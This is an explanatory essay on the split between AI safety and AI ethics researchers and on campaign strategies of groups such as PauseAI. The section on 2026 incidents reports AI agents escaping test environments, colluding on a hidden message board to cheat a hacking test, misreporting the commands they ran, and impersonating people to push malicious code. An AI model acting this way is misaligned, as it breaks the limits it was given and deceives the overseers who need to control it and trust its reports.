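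In the fullest reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan concedes that the label picks out assumptions common in Silicon Valley, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But people who share those assumptions can want opposite things, just as Democrats and Republicans do even though both believe in elections. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would lead to deaths that AI could prevent. Others accept the argument about AI risk but reject transhumanism altogether. Globaia, an educational organisation that summarised the original paper, notes that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and that not everyone linked to them holds all the views described.

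The two camps differ in both their factual beliefs and their values. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, since a person who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. But Bristow and colleagues find that safety researchers tend to count everyone equally, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Because of this difference, two people could agree that the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred and still disagree about how to spend a grant.

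The history of an idea cannot settle whether it is true. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, AI might still escape human control. Their theory matters more to the question of trust, because the public has to rely on experts' judgement about a risk that nobody can measure well, and it is reasonable to ask what else those experts believe. The theory is also much more damaging to people who are building AGI than to people who want to stop it. Torres is one of those who want to stop it, and Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

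### The safety camp's answers

Many people who warn of extinction are among the companies' most determined opponents. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI all want restrictions that would cost the industry far more than disclosure rules, so it is hard to see their warnings as advertising for it. The claim that such warnings weaken the case for regulation is also harder to defend now that Sanders and Casar have based their 2026 bill partly on them.

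The hype argument is stronger against company executives than against activists. In May 2023 some executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from September 2023, suggested a motive. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for regulation that would be expensive to comply with, which would protect large companies from start-ups. Activists can be sincere and still make an executive's sales pitch more convincing, which is a reason to criticise their judgement but not their honesty.

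A second reason for the distrust is that remedies for present harms may not restrain more capable systems. Documenting training data, paying data workers properly and labeling everything a model produces would not stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment. Bristow and colleagues report that the safety camp compares such remedies to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The comparison is unfair to one of the critics' proposals, since making companies answer for their products' output would also give them a reason to prevent escapes. But courts impose liability after the damage is done, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

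Safety advocates also argue about the burden of proof. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) responds to the Nature editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price cites the engineers who warned NASA that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle Challenger. Managers overruled them the night before it exploded. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights. Price takes that as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species, so anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs to be extraordinarily confident.

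A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. Price's rule shows that the risk deserves attention, but not how much of a limited budget it should get. Price wants people to care about both kinds of risk, and an ethics critic could agree in principle but doubt that the smaller harms would ever become the top priority.

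The dispute has also become personal. Safety researchers complain that critics call their concerns a fetish or a religion and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" instead of answering their arguments. Ethics researchers have heard their subjects called "pet issues", and some have suffered professionally for raising them. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper.

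### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Part of the diversion argument can be tested experimentally. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

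Each study had four groups of participants. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

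As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
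|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because a study that tests many hypotheses will produce some false alarms. Only one of the seven changes is negative, and its p-value is just above 0.05. Because it is the largest change in the table, it was worth testing again, but the effect disappeared in the third study, which had more participants. In every group of that study,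 people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming stories make the public forget about bias or job losses, but they cannot show what happens to funding or legislation. Participants could rate both dangers as severe, while foundations must divide limited money between organisations and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. Voters could stay just as worried about discrimination while their representatives wrote laws about something else. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, whereas the diversion argument is mainly about officials, editors and grant-makers, who have heard from lobbyists and experts for years.

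### What happened to research, rules and money

The best available data on diversion covers research. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of all accepted papers to 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so the growth in safety did not shrink their share. A count of papers cannot show whether ethics research would have grown faster without the competition.

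The same study suggests that little safety research deals directly with extinction. Only 28 of its 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Few safety papers dealt with the ethics camp's subjects either. About 11% of their abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and only eight safety abstracts mentioned race. Some of the gap exists because the study usually counted research on social bias as ethics.

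Company rules give the diversion argument more support. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that state which model abilities would trigger extra precautions. According to *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. A developer could therefore fully comply with its framework while its product treated Black users worse in housing or hiring. California's SB 53 also concentrates on catastrophic risk.

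This is evidence that the safety camp's priorities have shaped the rules. It is weaker evidence of diversion, because companies might otherwise have published no frameworks. Similarly, Coefficient Giving is close to effective altruism and might have spent its AI money on malaria nets if it had never taken up AI. Some in the safety camp also dispute that the ethics camp is at a financial disadvantage. Settling whether diversion occurred would require tracing what particular funders and legislators gave up, which neither the experiments nor the paper counts do.

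### After AI agents entered real systems

In 2023 critics could describe loss of control as science fiction. By September 2026 there had been three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and acted without authorisation on real outside systems. Moody (2026) describes all three in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, published on the technology blog Techdirt. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and produces easy headlines that hide the important issues. Gebru and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

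The details Moody reports are still alarming. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Investigators from METR found that the agents had set up a hidden message board, posted more than 70,000 messages and files to it in under a week, and formed teams. About 700 took part in the attack. They were looking for a general method of cheating on a hacking test, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

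In a second incident, during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to approve the change. In the third, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to share answers and impersonated its administrator, using a Cyrillic letter to imitate the username. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. Moody objects to human comparisons but admits that it is hard to find other words for such behaviour.

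These events weaken one argument made by some ethics researchers, that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Agents that can organise in the hundreds and break into another company clearly have some of those abilities. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. That is an expert's impression, and a sceptic can fairly reply that the agents were trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to take power.

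The incidents strengthened the argument about responsibility. OpenAI built the agents, ran the tests and failed to contain them, and saying that the agents "went rogue" makes all of that easy to overlook. The incidents also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. The maintainer an agent tried to deceive was a real person, and so were the staff of Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethical scientist when she criticised the pause letter. Moody ended up close to both camps, rejecting the warnings' vocabulary but reporting researchers' calls to slow down.

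Others did not change their minds. *Whose Safety?*, which appeared two months later, still describes the safety camp as having "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies" and deep ties to eugenics. A break-in at a software company does not address its main complaint, which is about whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

### Proposals to unite the camps

Several researchers have tried to measure the separation and propose ways to reduce it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that a small number of well-connected authors provided most of the links between the two. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 53% when the researchers shuffled the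 safety and ethics labels at random. Most academic networks probably depend on a few well-connected people in the same way.

Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests that would require a model both to resist manipulation and to treat social groups fairly. They also want joint conferences with reviewers from both fields, and research that combines the fields' methods. For example, safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help ethics researchers find the source of a bias, and ethics researchers know how to involve affected people in deciding which values a system should follow.

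Some obstacles to collaboration are practical. *Studying People to Study AI* draws on a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17. Researchers with technical backgrounds collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to place less value on research with human participants. The study recruited mostly through a conference designed to bring the two fields together, so the wider community may be more divided than the sample. According to the study, safety research has broadened in response to criticism and now includes governance and the wider systems in which people use AI.

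*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which the camps deal with each other. In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions and the influence of money, but it can also turn into personal attacks. In disengagement, researchers refuse to discuss the disagreement. They can get on with their work, but caricatures of the other side go unchallenged. In compartmentalised coexistence, the camps share conferences or divide up the work while talking past each other. This presents a united front to regulators, but problems that belong to both fields go unstudied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, in which the two sides state their disagreements openly and work together on selected problems.

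Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers on how directly each engaged with the other camp and how far it combined the two camps' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, 72 papers as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. The 95.4% figure exaggerates the hostility because they define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring also puts into this category any technical paper that had no reason to mention the other field.

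Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five subjects for joint work: what tests of AI can prove, how safeguards conflict, how open powerful models should be, what happens when many AI systems interact, and how public oversight could restrain the race between developers. Conflicting safeguards may be the easiest place to start. Researchers have found that filters meant to remove toxic language can harm speakers of African American English, so a measure one camp regards as protection can cause the discrimination the other camp studies.

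A joint project on language filters would not resolve most of the original accusations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately exclude funding, lobbying and philosophical differences such as longtermism from their study, though they acknowledge that money and politics may be the main causes of confrontation. Kasirzadeh also has a post at Google DeepMind, which some ethics critics would probably consider part of the problem. The two researchers accept that merging the communities may be undesirable anyway, because separate communities can pursue different questions without diluting them. Campaigners do not have to wait for scholars to settle these disputes, and some had already joined forces for the London march of February 2026.

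## Should AI safety groups build a mass movement?

PauseAI counted about 300 people at the London march of February 2026. The march was small for a protest, but marching was a departure for the AI safety camp. Most of its members have followed an inside strategy, seeking change through jobs in AI companies, expert advice and quiet lobbying. A mass movement strategy means organising large numbers of ordinary people to protest, vote and lobby. Supporters of both strategies want governments to restrain frontier AI, but they disagree about whether a popular movement would help or do lasting damage.

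### What the inside strategy won and lost

The inside strategy had its best year in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met repeatedly with prominent safety advocates. Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, says those meetings led to a British government institute that tests advanced models and to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that included transparency rules for AI developers. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024, and safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies had pushed for its requirements on transparency and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

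Much of this did not last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from November 2025, calls the gains fragile and notes that President Trump rescinded Biden's order. European lawmakers have delayed and scaled back the AI Act's main provisions, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The industry had also begun spending heavily on politics. In August 2025, its supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to help candidates who favour AI and oppose those who do not.

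The British institute has lasted better, outliving Sunak's government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists it among the bodies that tested the safeguards of Fable 5, then the company's most powerful model, before its launch. But Google DeepMind gave the institute no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, according to Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. This became public through press coverage of the open letter that PauseAI's British chapter had organised. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing suggests how outside pressure could support an institution that insiders built, though it does not prove that the letter was the cause.

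ControlAI follows a blunter version of the inside strategy. It has persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, explains the reasoning behind the lobbying plan he devised for ControlAI. He thinks most politicians and ordinary people have never heard of the risk, but policy groups treat them as if they had and needed careful persuading, and so worry too much about looking respectable. His argument favours telling the public plainly about the risk, but does not require organising them.

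### The case against a movement

Leicht published the best-known case against a movement in September 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares released their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht accepts that many people want AI regulated but doubts that fear of losing control of AI is their main reason. He argues that a movement big enough to impress politicians would therefore have to recruit people through worries about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies. Those causes are easier to campaign on, and he expects them to take over the movement, especially as the 2028 US election approaches.

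Leicht also thinks safety policy changes too quickly for a movement to follow. People who join a campaign for a particular law may see any change of demand as a betrayal. The Leave campaign united very different kinds of Eurosceptic around one policy, but that energy did not transfer to other issues after the Brexit referendum. Leicht says a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would already have an unworkable demand. Sanders and Casar put the same threshold in their bill a year later. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to help decide when to move on from seat belts to speed limits. AI safety campaigners have no comparable measure of extinction risk, so politicians could satisfy them with a law that sounds strict but does little.

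Leicht argues that a movement built by safety donors could undermine support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. He thinks they did so because the opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, looked genuine. If safety donors had built that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as astroturf, meaning a paid campaign disguised as a grassroots one. PauseAI US did lobby against the moratorium, but Leicht says its part was too small beside Bannon's for its opponents to exploit. In his view, politicians don't care much about the votes of a few thousand activists, but treat activists as a sign of what many other voters feel. They would stop doing so if they thought somebody had paid for the activism.

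Leicht also fears that people will judge experts by the loudest protesters. Moderates can benefit from a radical flank if the public can tell the two apart, but he doubts that it would, since few people know the field and the same donors might fund both. Days before Transformer's article appeared, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from someone described as a senior member of Stop AI. PauseAI, a separate organisation, also had to issue a statement condemning violence.

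Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety in 2021, is more worried about false claims. He told Transformer that passionate people with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation" would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He cited data centres' water use, on which the two sides disagree. Repeating an ally's exaggeration could damage a safety group's standing with experts, but correcting it could end the alliance.

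People on both sides of the argument worry about polarisation. Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, used to work in environmental policy and says the movement must avoid what happened to climate change in American politics "at all costs". His concern has some experimental support. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded whether they signed online petitions. They conclude that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise. They studied automation and the economy, so the result might not hold for extinction risk.

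Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for particular people, rather than one broad movement. He cites Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with laws on child sexual abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers and artists. A group with its own cause is harder to capture. His proposal does less to address the charge of astroturfing, though. He thinks it would help that the public would not see such groups as mainly about AI safety. But if safety donors were found to be funding them, they would look more deceptive than an open campaign for a pause.

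### The case for a movement

Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years and now runs PauseAI, the international organisation. The essay he and da Rui wrote in mid-2026 starts with PauseAI's Brussels conference that February, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think many legislators are in her position. Supporting a pause means opposing a rich industry that lobbies constantly, and the voters who share their concern seldom mention it. A volunteer in Australia commented on the essay that a politician's staff had said no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

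A few companies stand to gain a lot from rapid development, so they pay people to defend it. The public's worry may be larger in total, but it is spread among millions of people who have little time to act on it. Da Rui and Fournes want to organise enough of them for politicians to notice. They borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought movements impress leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Even a clumsy letter to a politician can help, because it shows that the writer cares enough to remember the issue at the next election.

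They want a mass movement to complement the inside strategy, in a division of labour in which researchers supply credibility, groups such as ControlAI and MIRI draft policy, and PauseAI supplies voters. They say the organisation must already exist when a disaster or scandal occurs, because the chance to agree a treaty might be short. They concede that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without strong public pressure, but argue that the incentives to continue with AI are far greater.

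PauseAI's leaders try to prevent capture by making a single demand, a pause secured by an international treaty, and by tightly controlling the group's name. National chapters adopt a common charter and use the PauseAI brand under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. In the comments, the leaders contrast their approach with Occupy Wall Street, which had many supporters but no clear demand. They think an industry or a party would struggle to redirect people who had joined to win one particular thing.

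That answers part of Leicht's objection. A call for a pause does not go out of date the way a numerical threshold does, since negotiators can set the threshold later. But da Rui and Fournes also say they would abandon the pause if a better instrument appeared, and members who had spent years demanding a pause might not follow them. The licence also governs only what chapters say, not why people join. One director of PauseAI Australia estimated in the comments that about half of new members were much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

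PauseAI recruits partly through those complaints. Its published roadmap proposes alliances with artists, parents, climate activists and unions, and its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" used fears about employment to start conversations about catastrophe. Accounts of the London march conflict, which makes the results hard to judge. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. A commenter who was there disagreed, saying that people at each table listed their concerns, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had settled on the pause beforehand. The commenter also complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned existential risk.

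Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, supports a different kind of movement. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes most existing advocacy as slow, led by experts and "disconnected from broader public energy". It argues that social movements suit a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably, because organised citizens could press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public wants.

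The lab wrote in *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) that such a movement would need shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. In mid-2025 it found people more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and saw no triggering event. Since then, data centres have given many communities a grievance, and the escaped agents of 2026 may count as a triggering event.

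Cathy Rogers told Transformer that climate groups can argue over tactics because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She was unsure that AI's critics could ever agree on one goal, though she suggested that regular meetings might help. Rogers hopes that many causes can find a common aim, whereas PauseAI's da Rui and Fournes have already chosen one and want people to unite behind it. The broader movement would grow faster, but Leicht has more reason to fear it.

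### The "Fable ban"

A commenter from the French safety organisation CeSIA agreed with most of the PauseAI essay but offered a counterexample. The US government had just carried out what commenters called the "Fable ban" without any visible public campaign for it.

The action was an export control order. On 12 June 2026 the government, citing national security, told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, but the company considered the jailbreak minor.

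Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes the order as part of a tougher White House approach, which included a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to powerful models.

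Fournes replied that politicians may sometimes act without public pressure, but that they will not agree to a lasting international pause without it, because such a pause would go against both a powerful industry and their own governments' wish to lead in AI. He accepted that persuading a president achieves more immediately than persuading voters. But he argued that the industry already spends heavily on access to people at the top, and that another leader can quickly cancel a president's orders.

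The order lasted 18 days, which fits his point about fragility, but it is weak evidence for a movement. The "ban" only restricted who could use two finished models, and officials may have lifted it because they had settled their security concern. The longer record is mixed. Neither Biden's order nor the British institute had organised public support, yet the order ended with a change of president while the institute survived a change of government. The AI Act was harder to undo than an executive order because it was a law, but lawmakers still weakened it. Legal form, money and the views of the next government all affect whether a rule lasts, and nobody has yet separated their effects from those of public support.

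### How money shapes the choice

PauseAI has had very little money to test its theory. Da Rui and Fournes say it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, while working in more than 15 countries, and that its reserves would run out in October 2026. They estimate that it needs $300,000 a year to survive. About $1 million a year would pay for more organisers and new chapters in Asia, and $3.5 million would pay for advertising and staff in several capitals.

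Other groups have far more money. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, and ControlAI's budget is roughly ten times PauseAI's, according to a comment that PauseAI's side posted under its own essay. Neither figure comes from the organisations' accounts. If the first is right, the institute spent about 28 times as much in one year as PauseAI has in three. PauseAI's side cited this gap to explain why so many more people had signed the institute's statement on superintelligence than PauseAI's. The CeSIA commenter had suggested that people who want a pause do not want to associate with PauseAI. Both explanations could be true, since a group with a poor reputation will struggle to raise money.

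Da Rui and Fournes treat the funding shortage as a reason to give, because a small grant would make a large difference to a neglected organisation. Their argument holds only if donors were wrong to stay away. Leicht thinks donors were right, and urges them to distance themselves "very clearly" from movement-building so that it does not discredit the policy groups they also fund.

A shared name can also put donors off. One commenter refused to give to either PauseAI or PauseAI US while Holly Elmore led the American group, even though the two are legally separate. The commenter objected to what they called personal attacks on people in the safety camp. PauseAI US's development director defended Elmore's practice of confronting people who help AI companies, and another reader was considering a donation because they liked Elmore's posts.

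Members' subscriptions could free a movement from some of these pressures. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, and PauseAI calls it the first self-supporting chapter. Money from members would also be the best reply to the charge of astroturfing. A lobbying group can operate on a few large grants, but a movement funded that way will always have trouble proving that it speaks for the public.

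### What evidence would settle it?

There is little strong evidence for or against building a mass movement, partly because no campaign for a pause has yet become one. The strongest evidence would be a law that passed, or survived a change of government, because constituents demanded it, or, on the other side, politicians who stopped listening to experts after protests began.

PauseAI has so far produced more activity than policy change. Eight members of the European Parliament attended the Brussels conference, the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and supporters have sent thousands of emails. The closest thing to a policy result is a suggestion made after the conference by Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI might restrict development beyond certain levels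 of capability. Lobbying outside the United States may also have less effect. One commenter guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to go through if it began with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number.

Research on messaging gives Leicht some support. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, which tested messages on 1,063 people, found more concern about nearer harms, such as those to jobs and children. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults that measured how willing they were to act after learning about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the trial and argues that campaigners should not open with extinction. A movement that follows this advice will recruit people who care most about something else. That might be fine if they also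 support a pause, but a survey taken minutes after people read a message cannot show what they will demand a year later.

Larger historical examples are harder to interpret. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, another forum post, estimates how much protest raised the chances of past restrictions on technology. It puts the effect at 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's effective moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and 10 to 30 for Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power. These figures are one writer's judgements. A commenter objected that none of the industries involved could spend as much on lobbying as AI companies can.

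Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the campaign against the British slave trade, which combined parliamentary allies with mass support and defeated a very profitable business. The campaign took twenty years, from 1787 to 1807, and slavery itself continued for about three decades more. People who expect superintelligence soon think they have less time than that.

PauseAI now has an online tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute and records how many do. For a more direct test, PauseAI could randomly choose which legislators hear from constituents first, then compare their statements and votes with those of the other legislators.

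## Are AI companies and their staff allies or opponents?

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence work for the companies trying to build it. Opponents of rapid AI development disagree about whether these employees are reducing the danger or helping their companies look responsible. The disagreement contributed to a public break between PauseAI and PauseAI US around the start of September 2026. Within about two weeks, several company leaders had also called for slower development, and campaigners had to decide how much to believe them.

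### Safety work inside the companies

AI companies employ researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, look for signs of deception and design safeguards. People who defend taking these jobs assume that the companies will keep building AI no matter whom they hire. If so, the models will probably be safer when cautious people work on them. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Coefficient Giving, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He also wrote at the time that AI had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future.

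Company staff also supply campaigners with evidence. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* cites warnings from current and former employees, and notes that PauseAI's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers spent years in the industry. In September 2026 campaigners took one insider's estimate to Downing Street. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Such an estimate is harder for a minister to dismiss when it comes from someone who studies the models professionally rather than from a protester.

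Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks campaigners give up too much for this kind of help. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she argued that technical safety research now depends almost entirely on the companies, because researchers either work for them or need their permission to examine the models. She called Carlsmith a sellout and said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She has also publicly criticised Hubinger.

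Elmore also objects to testing when nobody has to act on the results. She told Shapira that such a test "can almost be worse" than nothing, because it gives the impression that somebody has the problem under control. She suspects that people with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI partly hope that their company wins. In a June 2025 entry in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she accused effective altruists of being afraid to lose "legitimacy" by going against the companies.

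Defenders of working at AI companies usually reply that if cautious people leave, less cautious people will do the work. After the agents' escapes in the summer of 2026, one commenter asked critics of these jobs whether they regretted having discouraged safety researchers from taking them. In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore calls this reasoning the "Anthropic Defense" and sums it up as "the counterfactual made me do it". She means that a company can justify nearly anything by comparing itself with an imagined rival, and only has to be slightly better than its worst competitor.

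She is right that the argument is hard to disprove, since nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic was never founded. But her own claim that safety staff do more harm than good has the same weakness, because to show it she would have to know how fast the companies would have moved without them.

A more useful test is whether a safety team can change what its company does. A researcher who can delay a release has more influence than one whose report appears alongside the launch. Some people in the safety camp use roughly this test. They accept jobs that are almost entirely about safety, or that come with a detailed public commitment about how the employee will use their influence, and reject the rest.

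The argument about evidence is harder for Elmore to answer. Someone from PauseAI told a technical researcher that the group's meetings with politicians could not work without research like theirs to cite. Elmore would prefer the evidence to come from outside regulators with legal powers, who would certainly be more independent. But until governments create such regulators, campaigners have to get many recent facts about the most advanced models from the companies, their staff or outsiders to whom the companies give access.

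### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US. He did not reject its volunteers, and wrote that PauseAI looked forward to working with people in the United States. The two organisations had once been close. PauseAI used to list Elmore in its leadership team and, according to a Substack reply apparently by Elmore, the Future of Life Institute funded both groups.

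Fournes wrote in the email that PauseAI would go on criticising harmful actions but condemned attacks on anyone's character: "We do not make humans the problem. The problem is their actions." He considered such attacks incompatible with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. He also thought they would fail, because PauseAI could not vilify people it wanted to negotiate with, and because a movement that relied on shaming and personal drama would not last.

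Parts of this rule already appeared in PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters, which treats verbal aggression as a breach of nonviolence and forbids derogatory remarks. An earlier list of the group's values had no rule about character and promised not to "sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable". PauseAI became more explicit after the attacks on Sam Altman and his home in the spring of 2026, when Fortune profiled PauseAI and Stop AI as groups facing questions about the violence. In *Respectful dialogue*, PauseAI says that it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would serve its goals.

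The rule allows a campaigner to say that a company broke a promise, but not that its chief executive is a liar. The two are hard to separate in practice. When PauseAI itself accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, anyone who believed the accusation would probably also have trusted the company's leaders less, and PauseAI presumably wanted that.

### Elmore's case for naming people

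Elmore had defended her approach before the break, in two June 2026 blog posts called "On callouts". In the first she argued that holding back from correcting people who build dangerous AI would be selling out the world for their comfort. In the second she said that everyone she had called out had already made a "deal with the devil" by siding with an AI company.

She also has practical reasons. She believes that the situation is an emergency, that people find polite criticism easy to ignore, and that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, even if the person resents it at the time. She also says callouts bring PauseAI US donations and recruits. Her supporters add that people often do not allow themselves a harsh thought until someone else has said it in public, so an outspoken critic makes it easier for others to speak up.

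Elmore also criticises people who don't work for AI companies, including Yudkowsky, who wants frontier AI shut down, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in detail on his blog. Mowshowitz objects when a company trains a model on the model's own written reasoning, since this can teach it to hide what it is doing. Elmore complained to Shapira that Mowshowitz raises this objection and then uses the model anyway. In her view, his use of the model reassures readers more than his criticism worries them.

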